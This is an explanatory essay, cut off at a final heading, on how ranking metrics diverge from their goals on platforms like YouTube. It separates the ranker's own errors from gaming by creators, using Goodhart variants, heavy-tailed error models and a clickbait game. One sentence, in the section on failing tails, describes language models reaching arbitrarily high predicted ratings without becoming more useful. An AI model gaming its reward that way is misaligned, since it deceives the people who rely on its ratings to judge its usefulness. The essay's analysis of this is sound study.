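# Ranking failures: telling the ranker's own errors in the tail from gaming by content creators

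## How a ranking metric can come apart from its goal

A recommender system selects a few items from a large stock to show each user. Video platforms, social networks, news sites and shops all use one. Its core is the ranker, which scores the available items and decides what to show to whom. The items come from suppliers, who may be individual creators, publishers or automated channels, and the content pool is everything available at a given moment. A ranker cannot directly measure how good an item is for a user, so engineers have it maximise a metric, which is a measurable quantity such as predicted clicks or watch time. The goal is whatever the metric is meant to serve, such as a viewer's satisfaction or a child's welfare.

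A ranking metric may track its goal well enough over most of the pool. But users mostly see the tail, the few items with the highest metric values, and sometimes an item there is bad by the standard the metric was meant to serve. The ranker may have selected so strongly that it reached unusual content for which the metric no longer tracks the goal, or content creators may have made the item to fit the metric. These two cases look much the same to the user but need different repairs.

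### One video's path through YouTube

YouTube's engineers have published enough about their recommender for an outsider to trace a video through it. The papers date from 2024 to 2026 and cover different components, so a path pieced together from them may not match the system on any one day.

Suppose a creator uploads a twelve-minute lesson on sharpening kitchen knives. It joins billions of other videos, and the system first needs a compact description of it. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that compresses a video's content features, such as its text, images and sound, into a short sequence of codes. Training makes the codes more similar for videos that people often watch in the same session, so the knife lesson should get codes similar to those of other cooking lessons.

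The next stage, candidate generation, is a coarse filter that cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's course for developers. In the version that He and colleagues built, a language model takes a viewer's watch history and current context and generates the codes of videos that the viewer is likely to click. It is trained on clicks from YouTube's logs, and a hand-designed reward determines how much each click counts. Someone who has watched two cooking videos this evening may well get the knife lesson as a candidate.

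Another model then predicts how the viewer would respond to each candidate, including the probability of a click, a save or a dismissal, and the expected watch time. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this model the User Engagement Model.

A list of predictions is not yet an order, and the system has to boil them down to one score. Many platforms use a weighted sum and tune the weights by experiment. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe what YouTube put in place of such a formula. With a single objective, the score of a video for a given user is

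score = p(click) / [p(click) + p(abandon)] × lift

Here p(click) is the probability that the user clicks on the video when looking at it, and p(abandon) is the probability that the user gives up on the whole page at that point. Lift is the expected future reward after a click minus the expected future reward if the user leaves the page. In an invented example, the knife lesson has a click probability of 0.10, an abandonment probability of 0.05 and a lift of 6, so it scores 4. A rival with a more lurid thumbnail has a click probability of 0.20, the same abandonment probability and a lift of 3, so it scores 2.4. A ranker that used only click probability would put the rival first.

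The reward in the lift term is what Wu and colleagues call user satisfaction on watches, which YouTube also has to measure. Further rules adjust the order for factors such as diversity, and about ten videos reach the screen. The system occasionally promotes a random candidate to the top to collect data on items it would otherwise rarely show.

Suppose a viewer watches nine minutes of a twelve-minute YouTube video with advertisements. Under its partner programme, YouTube pays the creator 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on the video's watch page. For Shorts, its short vertical videos, the creator receives 45% of an allocation that depends on views. More than 3 million creators belong to the programme. From February 2027, YouTube will require new applicants for advertising revenue to have 8,000 qualified watch hours in a year or 20 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days. Views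 and watch hours are closely related to the quantities that the ranker predicts. Under these terms, the creator earns the same from a view whether or not the viewer was glad afterwards to have watched.

The record of those nine minutes also becomes training data. Wu and colleagues train their ranking model continuously on user behaviour from the past few days, so if the knife lesson does well one evening, similar videos can score higher for similar viewers.

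Each viewing therefore affects what appears on the screen a month later in two ways. It becomes training data, which changes the ranker even if no supplier does anything. It also affects suppliers' income and audience statistics, which change what they decide to make even if the ranker stays the same.

### Metric and goal

According to its help pages, YouTube's recommender aims to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise viewers' long-term satisfaction. YouTube can't measure either goal directly. In *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), its engineers write that they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction" and model noisy behaviour instead. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) make the point more generally in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, where they say that someone who wants to know what users like ends up measuring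 what users click on. Staff couldn't judge billions of videos for every viewer either, so the platform needs a metric it can collect automatically after each viewing.

The justification for using such a number is that it correlates with the goal. When YouTube explained in 2012 why it now favoured watch time over views, it wrote that more watching "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". This is plausible for ordinary viewing, but YouTube came to think it incomplete. In a later account of its recommender, YouTube says that it also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Since most viewings go unrated, a machine-learning model predicts the missing ratings. The new metric is probably closer to the goal than watch time alone, but it is still a metric, and for most viewings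 it relies on a guess about how the viewer would have rated the video.

People can also disagree about the goal, so anyone who calls a ranking a failure has to say which goal it failed to meet. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It does not want to recommend those videos, so viewer satisfaction is not its only goal. With small children, the goal is even harder to settle, because toddlers don't fill in surveys and what holds their attention may not be what their parents would choose.

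### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975. As Thomas and Uminsky recount, central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had a stable relationship to it, and in most countries the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. Goodhart wrote more broadly that an observed statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

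Neither sentence gives a mechanism. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in 2017, and Manheim and Garrabrant defined them more precisely in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for the metric's errors. The video with the highest predicted watch time probably owes some of its lead to an overestimate.
- Extremal Goodhart: selection on the metric reaches a region where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Watch time might track enjoyment up to an hour, while the very longest times belong to videos that play on in empty rooms.
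- Causal Goodhart: the ranker's owner intervenes, and the intervention itself breaks the relation. A site that starts the next video automatically can raise watch time without making anyone enjoy the videos more.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with different goals from the owner's breaks the relation. In 2012 YouTube reported that some creators were deliberately making their videos longer in the hope of more watch time, and warned them that it might not work.

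Extremal and adversarial Goodhart are hard to tell apart in a ranking. An analyst has to rule out regressional and causal Goodhart first, because either can make a high-scoring item disappoint even when its content is ordinary and no supplier is gaming the ranking.

### Regressional Goodhart: a disappointing item that is still the best choice

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model the metric equals the goal plus random noise:

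M = G + X

An item can get a high M from a high G, from a lucky X or, most often, from some of both. Suppose that G and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0. An item with metric value m then has the expected goal value

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(X)]

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An item that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and an item that scores 3 is worth 1.5. Both items are worth less than their scores, but their order is still right, so a ranker that skipped the top item would do worse.

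Selecting from more items widens the shortfall between the top item's metric value and its goal value, but it also yields a better item on average. If the goal and the metric's error both have variance 1, the top-scoring item out of a thousand has a metric value of about 4.6 and an expected goal value of about 2.3. Out of a million, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4, so the shortfall grows by half. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. A more accurate metric reduces it, and an owner who only wants unbiased forecasts can lower the scores to correct for it.

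A higher score implies a higher expected goal value only under certain assumptions. Suppose that the knife lesson went up an hour ago and has had few views, so the variance of its noise is 3 instead of 1. A score of 4 then implies an expected goal value of only 1, and an older video with a score of 3 and the ordinary noise is the better choice. Discounting each score according to its reliability fixes this problem. Noise that occasionally produces enormous errors is more troublesome. The highest scores can then consist almost entirely of error, and the expected goal value falls back towards the pool's average as the score rises.

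An owner can check for the benign case by comparing scores with a separate measurement of the goal. YouTube withholds some survey answers from the training of its prediction model, and one could plot the ratings in such answers against the model's predictions. Under the simple regressional model, actual ratings rise more slowly than predicted ones but keep rising. If they fall at the highest predictions, that model alone doesn't explain the pattern. YouTube's account doesn't include results for the withheld answers.

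An overall correlation is a poor substitute for that curve. Wu and colleagues check their model on the randomly promoted candidates, which makes the check less dependent on the ranker's own choices. But few random candidates come from the tail, and ten bad items among ten thousand would barely change the correlation. Even the full curve would not distinguish the ranker's own errors from gaming, because it can bend down in the same way whether the bad videos were already in the pool or creators made them to score well.

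### Causal Goodhart: the platform moves the metric

Causal Goodhart occurs only when the owner intervenes in the system being measured, rather than just choosing among existing items. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone who relies on a model of wind speeds and builds many windmills in one area can change the wind enough to make the model wrong, even if it was correct before.

They distinguish interventions by where the owner acts in the causal chain. The owner can act on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. For example, smooth playback makes people both watch longer and enjoy a video more. If a platform gives every video smooth playback, both increase, but the remaining differences in watch time have other causes and may be a weaker sign of enjoyment. The owner can also act on a step between the goal and the metric. A viewer who is enjoying the evening ordinarily chooses another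 video, which adds watch time. Autoplay removes that choice, so watch time accumulates whether or not the viewer is enjoying the evening. Finally, the owner can change the metric directly, for example by starting to count silent previews as watch time.

A ranker can also distort its own metric. Videos placed at the top of the page get more views, so a ranker that sorts by total views is partly measuring its earlier decisions. YouTube says that in 2008 it was still sorting videos by popularity to fill a single trending page. Wu and colleagues' formula reduces this effect by using the probability that a user clicks on a video after looking at it, which partly accounts for position.

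Timing and breadth help to rule out causal Goodhart. A product change should shift the metric from the day it takes effect, including for many videos whose makers changed nothing. Switching autoplay off for a random group of users should undo its effect in that group. The test is imperfect, since autoplay may favour some kinds of video over others. Still, if a problem is confined to a narrow set of top-scoring videos and no product change preceded it, it is hard to attribute to the platform's own intervention.

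When a teacher alters test scores, Manheim and Garrabrant classify it as causal Goodhart only if the teacher is using the scores to pursue their own goal. If the teacher is an agent working under someone else's scheme, they classify it as adversarial.

### Two disputed cases

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) acknowledged that in March 2012 the site was choosing which videos to suggest based on clicks. A spokeswoman later told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had switched to watch time to reduce "clickbait", videos that lure viewers with a deceptive promise. In 2017, parents and journalists drew attention to YouTube videos that put familiar children's characters into violent or sexual scenes. The affair became known as Elsagate, after the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. The ranker may have recommended videos that would have been made anyway, or people may have made them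 because the ranker rewarded them.

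## Where the definitions draw the line between ranker and supplier

The same Elsagate video can be an example of both extremal and adversarial Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant define extremal Goodhart by how the relation between metric and goal broke, and adversarial Goodhart by who broke it. Although calling a video extremal sounds like blaming the ranker and calling it adversarial sounds like blaming the people who made it, the definitions don't divide the blame that neatly.

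### How the relation fails in the tail

Extremal Goodhart has two subtypes, model insufficiency and change in regime. In model insufficiency, one relation between metric and goal holds everywhere, but the people who chose the metric learned only a simplified version of it. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

M = G(s) + G′(s)

where s is a state of the world, here a video, and G′(s) is the error that the simplification leaves. The error is small for ordinary videos and large for extreme ones.

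Suppose a viewer's enjoyment depends on the minutes watched, t, according to G = t − t²/100. Engineers who have data only on viewings of up to ten minutes see enjoyment rise almost in step with time, because the squared term never exceeds 1 in that range, so they adopt M = t as their metric. But enjoyment peaks at 50 minutes and falls to zero at 100. A ranker that maximizes M will favor viewings longer than 50 minutes, even though enjoyment declines beyond that point.

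In a change of regime, the relation itself is different beyond some boundary a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a

G = M + y if M > a

Here x and y are errors that behave differently. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its limit, so the damage at the highest readings is worse than the readings suggest. The videos that keep playing in empty rooms are another case.

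In practice, the two cases differ in what could have warned the engineers. They might have found the squared term by fitting a better curve to the viewings they already had. To detect y, they would have needed observations from the tail, because viewings from below the boundary contain no information about it.

### How a supplier breaks it

The agent in adversarial Goodhart may act on its own account, or it may respond to an incentive that the owner created.

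Campbell's law belongs to agents acting on their own account. The social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. In the simple model, R stands for the regulator, here the ranker's owner, and A for the agent, here a supplier:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

X is the part of the owner's metric that has nothing to do with the owner's goal. Suppose X is the number of extra viewers a lurid thumbnail attracts, and G_A is the number of vitamin pills a video sells per viewer. Their product is the number of pills sold to the extra viewers. Luridness and pill sales may be unrelated among videos in general. But the supplier uploads only videos for which the product is high, though it would have no reason to consider thumbnails if there were no ranker. When the ranker then selects for G_R + X, the lurid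 videos it finds therefore tend to sell pills.

The supplier has to know, at least roughly, what the owner selects for. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a real example from electricity markets, where a system with known criteria optimises prices and production. A company that owns a power plant can schedule maintenance to move the price in its favour, and Enron did so legally.

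In the cobra effect, the owner supplies the motive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and that people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant express the incentive as an addition to the agent's goal:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + M_R

A creator who used to care only about teaching people to sharpen knives now also cares about watch time, because longer viewing can bring in more advertising money. In the normal cobra effect, the creator changes a cause of the metric that the owner had overlooked, perhaps because it had never varied. For example, if nobody used to hold back the promised demonstration until the end, the owner had no reason to think of delay as a source of watch time. A creator who adds six minutes of stalling now uses delay to increase watch time, which is causal Goodhart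 carried out by the creator instead of the owner.

In the non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects items and doesn't alter them. For example, a channel with a thousand finished clips might publish only the ten with the highest expected watch time. This adds ten extreme items to the pool and keeps 990 ordinary ones out of it.

On YouTube, a cobra effect is possible for creators who share in its advertising revenue. The pill seller differs from them because he makes his money from pills and would behave the same way if YouTube paid him nothing.

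### Two labels for one video

Manheim and Garrabrant say explicitly that an agent can cause damage by creating extremal effects, worsening regressional ones or intervening causally. Each mechanism can therefore occur whether or not a supplier causes it. The examples below are invented.

| How the relation breaks | No supplier responds to the ranking | A supplier responds to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
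| Regressional | Out of many similar videos, the one with the luckiest overestimate comes top | A channel uploads fifty near-identical videos so that one of them gets a lucky overestimate |
| Extremal | A ten-hour recording of rain, made for a sound archive, tops a watch-time ranking | A channel makes ten-hour recordings of rain because very long videos top the ranking |
| Causal | The platform switches on autoplay and watch time rises | A creator delays the promised demonstration and watch time rises |

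The two rain recordings could be identical, get the same score and leave viewers equally dissatisfied, so inspecting the videos wouldn't tell them apart. The archive would have made its recording without the ranking, whereas the channel made its recording because of it.

The channel's recording is both extremal and adversarial, so asking which one it is makes no sense. The ranker's owner can learn more by asking how many of the bad items in the tail would still be there if no supplier had responded to the ranking.

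### What a ranker can do by itself

In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal set-up, the owner picks a threshold c and admits every state whose metric value is at least c. A ranker with a fixed content pool works in much the same way. A stricter or looser threshold changes which videos it shows, but it can't create new ones, so if the pool holds no strange videos, it won't show one however strict the threshold is.

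A failure that is purely the ranker's therefore needs strange content that somebody made for other reasons. Upload dates offer a partial check, since a video that is older than the metric can't be a response to it. (It may be a response to an earlier metric, which is why the check is only partial.)

A state can also include the viewer and the moment, because the ranker chooses a video for a particular viewer at a particular time, and an ordinary video can be a strange choice. A horror trailer may suit the adults it is aimed at and still be a terrible thing to show a three-year-old who taps on every face. A thousand videos and a million viewers make a billion pairings, and a ranker could find harmful ones among them even if every video were good for somebody. Showing that the pool of videos was fine therefore doesn't rule out an error by the ranker.

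Earlier selection also influences how the pool changes over time. Manheim and Garrabrant note in a footnote that selection can cut off everything below a threshold, but it can also work as it does in evolution, where the states selected in one generation determine which states are likely in the next. On a video platform, this happens when creators look at what did well and make more of it.

### Creators who copy without understanding

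It is not obvious that a creator who copies a feature of popular videos counts as an adversary. She may have noticed that videos with a red arrow in the thumbnail get a lot of views and added one to hers, without ever having heard of watch time or click probability.

She meets the broad definition because she is an agent, she wants views rather than the viewer's satisfaction, and her actions help break the relation between metric and goal. She doesn't fit Campbell's law, which requires her to know that the owner selects on a metric. She fits the cobra effect only if she gets a share of the revenue, because the owner has then tied her goal to the metric, whether or not she understands the connection.

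Manheim's later classification puts her under accidental steering, which occurs when several agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate. Unlike what he calls "adversarial optimization", it doesn't require an opponent who has a model of the victim and uses it to pick out the cases that the victim handles badly. In his simplest version, the metric works up to a value a and reverses beyond it. No single agent can push the system past a, but together they can. Similarly, a red arrow on one thumbnail in a thousand may well point to something worth seeing, but if every thumbnail has one, viewers learn nothing from it, and no individual creator caused that.

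Manheim takes an example of accidental steering from academic research. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates a community of laboratories that use different methods and compete for positions on the strength of their publications. By assumption, none of them cheats or changes its methods in order to publish more. But laboratories that publish more have more "progeny", because their students start new laboratories and others imitate their methods. Careless methods spread because they produce publishable results faster, including false ones. Over generations, methods get worse and the rate of false discoveries rises. Attempts to replicate published results slow the decline but don't stop it.

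The process needs only Darwin's conditions for natural selection: traits vary, the variation affects success, and successors inherit it. Thumbnails, titles and plots vary, the ranker gives some of them more views, and creators imitate those. A platform could fill up with videos that exploit its metric even if no creator knows what the metric is. The analogy is limited because the simulation assumes that carelessness raises output, while whether bad videos score better than good ones depends on the platform and its metric.

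We can't tell from outcomes alone whether the people involved were scheming. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the probability that a study detects a real effect. In social and behavioural science papers, average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and had not risen in about half a century, despite repeated appeals for larger studies. They acknowledge that researchers may have worked out that small, cheap studies help their careers. But power could also have stayed this low if researchers were doing their best with methods that had spread because earlier users of them did well.

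Real communities probably contain some of each. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates both processes together. Its agents choose how much to pursue the proxy and how much to pursue a goal they sincerely share, while competition spreads the practices of those who do well on the proxy. The agents' commitment to the shared goal held back the drift towards practices that serve only the proxy, but competition limited how far they could act on that commitment. The outcome differed from what either process produced alone. So a few creators who care about children might slow the spread of bad children's videos but still lose ground to those who copy whatever is popular.

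Blind copyists' videos count as part of the suppliers' response rather than the ranker's errors, because they would not exist if the ranking had not rewarded earlier videos. Calling these copyists adversaries is still misleading. It suggests that they could be outwitted, but keeping the metric secret has no effect on people who never knew it. The ranker also contributes more here than in the pill seller's case, because its rankings determined which videos looked worth copying.

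### A failing tail with no adversary

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how much damage selection can do when nobody responds to it. They used the simple model of regressional Goodhart, M = G + ξ, in which the metric M is the goal G plus an error ξ that they call the discrepancy, but they let ξ follow distributions besides the normal one. They assumed at first that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They then kept only the top fraction of items by metric value and asked whether M and G were still correlated among them.

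How scores relate to quality among the top-scoring items depends on the tail of the discrepancy. If both goal and discrepancy follow normal distributions, the correlation falls towards zero very slowly. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, quality rises to a plateau. Under a power law, where the probability of a discrepancy of size x falls off only as x to the power −β, very large errors are far more common. The correlation at the top then turns negative, so among items that pass a high threshold, those with higher scores tend to be worse.

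This follows from a property of power laws. Consider an item with goal value g that has passed a threshold m. Provided that m is high enough, its expected metric value is

m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

With β = 5 and a threshold of 10, items worth 0 that pass the threshold score 13.3 on average, while items worth 1 that pass score 13.0. The worse items score higher because they need a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error an item needs, the further it is expected to overshoot the threshold.

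When the goal also follows a power law, the correlation between M and G among the very top items depends on which tail is heavier. It approaches 1 if the goal has the heavier tail and becomes negative if the discrepancy does. The model involves no gaming by suppliers and no new items.

A strong correlation over the whole pool offers little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the case with a bounded goal to derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With an overall correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 49%. With 0.99, it is the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. A video site that shows ten items out of billions is far more selective than that. These limits don't apply in every case. In one of their calculations, with power laws on both sides and a very small discrepancy, the reversal appeared only when selection reached about one item in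 four million.

The harm is also limited as long as the discrepancy is independent of the goal. When the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, average quality climbs as selection gets stronger, then falls back to the average of the unselected pool, where the ranker does as well as random choice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a similar failure in language models trained to earn high predicted ratings from people. If the prediction errors are heavy-tailed, some models can achieve arbitrarily high predicted ratings while being no more useful than the model training started from.

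A ranker does worse than choosing at random only if its metric makes its largest errors on the worst items. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the discrepancy averages zero at every level of quality but has a heavier tail where quality is lower. Expected quality then falls without limit as selection gets stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence altogether and gives an example in which quality can't go below 0 and low-quality items tend to have the largest discrepancies. As the threshold m rises, expected quality shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means the discrepancy has a lighter tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to about a quarter. Expected quality falls faster here when the tail is lighter, so the link between quality and error can matter as much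 as the size of the errors.

This pattern is plausible for videos. A lesson on knife-sharpening can attract clicks in only a limited number of ways, whereas a video that can shock, mislead or puzzle its viewers may occasionally get an enormous number of clicks. The models establish that a tail full of bad items doesn't prove gaming, though they don't establish that any platform's errors are distributed this way.

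A heavy-tailed discrepancy also doesn't rule out gaming. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the possibility that bad actors could feed a system data designed to make the tail heavier.

They also warn against relying on tests with a fixed set of data, because an algorithm in use changes the data it later receives. Their example, which involves a user instead of a supplier, is a simulated recommender that adjusts its suggestions to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The designer underestimates this drift. Over 100,000 candidate settings, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best available setting would have reached 56,539. A test that held the user's tastes constant would have missed this, just as a test that holds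 the content pool constant will miss suppliers' responses.

### Two comparisons and a worked example

Two comparisons can separate the ranker's own errors from gaming by suppliers, which inspecting the videos can't do. In a fixed-pool comparison, an analyst changes the ranker and keeps the content pool the same. In a fixed-ranker comparison, the analyst keeps the ranker the same and lets suppliers respond. In both, the analyst looks at how much the outcome changes.

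A hypothetical site has 900 ordinary videos, ranked from 1 to 900. Each video's score and quality both equal 9 minus rank/100, so the best has 8.99 and the worst has 0. The site also has 4 odd videos, each with a score of 12 and a quality of 1. Across all 904 videos, the correlation between score and quality is 0.96.

A strict ranker shows the ten highest-scoring videos, which are the 4 odd ones and the 6 best ordinary ones. The 6 ordinary videos have an average quality of just under 9, but the average for all ten is 5.8. A mild ranker draws ten videos at random from the top 200, which consist of the 4 odd videos and 196 good ordinary ones. The quality of the videos it shows is 7.9 on average.

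Now suppliers notice the odd videos and add 96 copies, so the pool contains 100 of them. The strict ranker then shows only odd videos, and half of the mild ranker's top 200 are odd.

| Expected quality of the videos shown | Original pool (4 odd videos) | Flooded pool (100 odd videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild ranker | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Strict ranker | 5.8 | 1.0 |

In the fixed-pool comparison (first column), a stricter ranker lowers quality by 2.1 points. In the fixed-ranker comparison (first row), the suppliers' copies lower it by 3.1 points with the mild ranker. Both changes together lower it by 6.9 points, from 7.9 to 1.0. Neither change causes the remaining 1.7 points by itself; they arise because a strict ranker is more exposed to copies. Six copies are enough to fill the strict ranker's ten places with odd videos, whereas with the mild ranker, quality falls to 1.0 only when there are 196 copies.

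Because of this remainder, there is no single correct answer to how much of the loss was the ranker's fault. An analyst who starts from the original pool finds that strictness lowers the score by 2.1 points. One who studies the site after the flood compares 4.7 with 1.0 and finds that it lowers the score by 3.7. With 200 or more odd videos in the pool, both rankers score 1.0, and the same comparison would suggest that strictness makes no difference. An analyst who arrives late can therefore find no fault with a ranker whose choices started the problem.

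The strict ranker's result in the flooded pool is also worse than chance, since ten videos drawn at random from all 1,000 would average 4.1. This can happen because score and quality diverge only for bad videos, as in the models where the discrepancy depends on the goal.

Neither comparison shows anyone's motives. The 96 copies do the same damage whether they come from people who worked out the scoring rule or from people who imitated what they saw on the front page. Both comparisons also take the 4 original odd videos as given, although someone may have made them to suit an earlier version of the ranking.

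The number of copies is also an assumption, and in practice it would depend on the ranker. Before the flood, the mild ranker includes any given odd video in one selection out of twenty, while the strict ranker includes it in all of them. Creators therefore have far more reason to copy an odd video under the strict ranker. So a flooded pool with a mild ranker may rarely occur, and some of the damage that the example attributes to suppliers would be due to how strictly the site ranked videos.

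## Models of creators competing for an engagement ranking

The example of the flooded pool assumed that suppliers would add 96 copies, but game theory can be used to derive their response. The modeller specifies what creators want, what they can make and how the platform ranks it, then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no creator could gain by changing only their own choice. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) applies this method to a platform that ranks by engagement, such as clicks, watch time and reposts. Creators in the game can raise engagement by making better content or by gaming the ranking with tricks such as a sensational thumbnail.

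### The clickbait game

Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality and how much trickery to put into it. The creator pays for production whether or not anyone watches. A user then arrives, and the platform discards every item that would leave this user worse off than watching nothing. It shows the remaining item with the highest engagement, breaking ties at random. The creator of that item receives a payoff of 1 and the others receive nothing.

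Quality here means effort that benefits users, and tricks are effort that harms them. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. The game doesn't specify the source of the payoff of 1, so it can describe both a creator who earns a share of advertising revenue and the pill seller, who only needs viewers.

In the simplest version everything is linear:

engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = quality − tricks/t + α

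creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is an item's value to the user if its creator made no effort. A unit of quality takes 1 unit of effort, and a unit of tricks takes γ, which is less than 1.

Suppose that t = 2, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, and that a creator wants a knife-sharpening video to have an engagement of 5. With 5 units of quality and no tricks, the video costs 5 to make and gives the user a utility of 6. With 1 unit of quality and 4 units of tricks, it costs only 1.4, and the user's utility is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The ranker scores the two videos equally, although the user would only just accept the second. Tricks alone would cost 0.5, but the user's utility would be −1.5 and the platform would discard the video.

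These two videos only illustrate the costs. No creator would make either one, because even the lower cost, 1.4, exceeds the value of being shown, which is 1. The most engaging item anyone would make costs 1 and has an engagement of 4, from 0.67 units of quality and 3.33 units of tricks.

### What the creators make

With two creators and identical users, both creators vary what they make, because if one always made the same item, the other could beat it by adding slightly more tricks. In equilibrium, creators break even on average with every item they make. For example, an item that costs 0.6 has an engagement of 3 and wins 60% of the time. A fifth of the items contain no quality and up to 2 units of tricks. The others contain more tricks and just enough quality to keep the user's utility at 0.

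Immorlica and colleagues' equilibrium formulas give the following averages for the item the user watches when there are two creators, t = 2 and α = 1.

| What the platform ranks by | Cost of tricks (γ) | Quality | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.39 | 3.15 | 0.01 |
| Engagement | 0.25 | 0.14 | 2.25 | 0.08 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
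| Random choice | any | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Quality and tricks rise together in this game. Users tolerate up to 2 units of tricks in an item with no quality, and each further unit must come with another half unit of quality to keep them watching. Immorlica and colleagues prove more generally that, if users are identical and tricks take effort or money, then of any two items made in equilibrium, the one with more tricks has at least as much quality. If users differ in tolerance, the proof covers only items aimed at the same type of user. We should therefore expect carefully made videos with lurid thumbnails, and good production doesn't rule out gaming.

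The first four rows of the table show that the average quality of what users watch falls as tricks become more expensive. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the linear version with identical users. The prize for being shown limits how much a creator will spend, and more expensive tricks use up more of that money, leaving less for quality. Ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality only when tricks are free.

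But the user's utility rises in this example, from 0 to 0.33, because when tricks are harder, more creators stop before they have used up the user's patience. So the theorem is about useful effort on content and does not show that users are better off when gaming is easy. This matters for the suggestion by Immorlica and colleagues that platforms publish their metrics to make gaming easier.

Even when tricks are free, content can be poor if users differ. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case with N types of user whose tolerances are far apart. Average quality is at most 1/N under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking, because creators target one type at a time and a smaller audience justifies less spending on quality. In a similar case with many types, engagement ranking even produces less engagement than quality ranking, although it produces the most engagement possible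 from any fixed pool of content. If users are identical, engagement ranking can't produce less engagement than quality ranking.

Users can also do worse under engagement ranking than under random recommendations. Identical users always do worse if α is positive, and both methods leave them with a utility of 0 if α is zero or negative. Random choice does well in the table because it gives creators no reason to put in any effort, and an item made without effort is worth 1 to the user. It also draws only from items that the user would accept, so the result is a poor guide to what would happen if YouTube picked at random from billions of uploads. In a closely related version of the game for watch time, with two types of user, users can do better or worse than under random recommendations, depending on how far apart the two types' tolerances are.

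Immorlica and colleagues assume that users know what an item is worth to them before they consume it. This fits clickbait badly, because a deceptive thumbnail works when users don't know. They acknowledge the simplification and, for a platform that ranks by clicks, reinterpret the assumption to mean that a user whose utility falls below zero leaves the platform. That seems more plausible for regular visitors, who have learned what to expect, than for someone who clicks on a misleading title for the first time.

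### A check against Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues tested whether quality and tricks are positively correlated, using survey data from an audit of Twitter's ranking. The 1,730 participants had answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one, including how angry the author seemed on a scale from 0 to 4. Immorlica and colleagues used the anger rating to measure tricks and the number of favourites, Twitter's heart reactions, to measure quality.

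The rank correlation between the two was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For political tweets it was 0.09 and 0.14 respectively, and for other tweets 0.05 and 0.004, with the 0.004 statistically indistinguishable from zero. The theory predicts positive correlations, but these are weak. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the anger scale differently.

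A bigger problem is that favourites are a form of engagement, which in the model is the sum of quality and tricks. If anger makes readers more likely to press the heart button, angry tweets will collect more favourites even when they are no better than calm ones. Favourites also depend on how many people saw a tweet, so a ranker that promotes angry tweets would create some correlation between anger and favourites even if authors ignored the ranking.

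The results for other emotions are a further reason to doubt this measure. Immorlica and colleagues found positive correlations with favourites for many other emotions in the survey, including positive ones, which they say have no clear interpretation within their model. A simpler explanation is that emotional tweets are more popular. In the personalised feed, the correlation is also higher for all tweets together than for political or other tweets separately, so some of it probably reflects a difference between the two groups, for example if political tweets are both angrier and more popular.

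Angrier tweets in the data tend to have slightly more favourites, but this doesn't establish whether their authors put more work into them. A better test would be to have people rate the tweets for accuracy or care without seeing the favourites. Even these ratings would describe the tweets at only one moment, while the theory is about how the ranking changes what authors do.

### Choosing a topic or an amount

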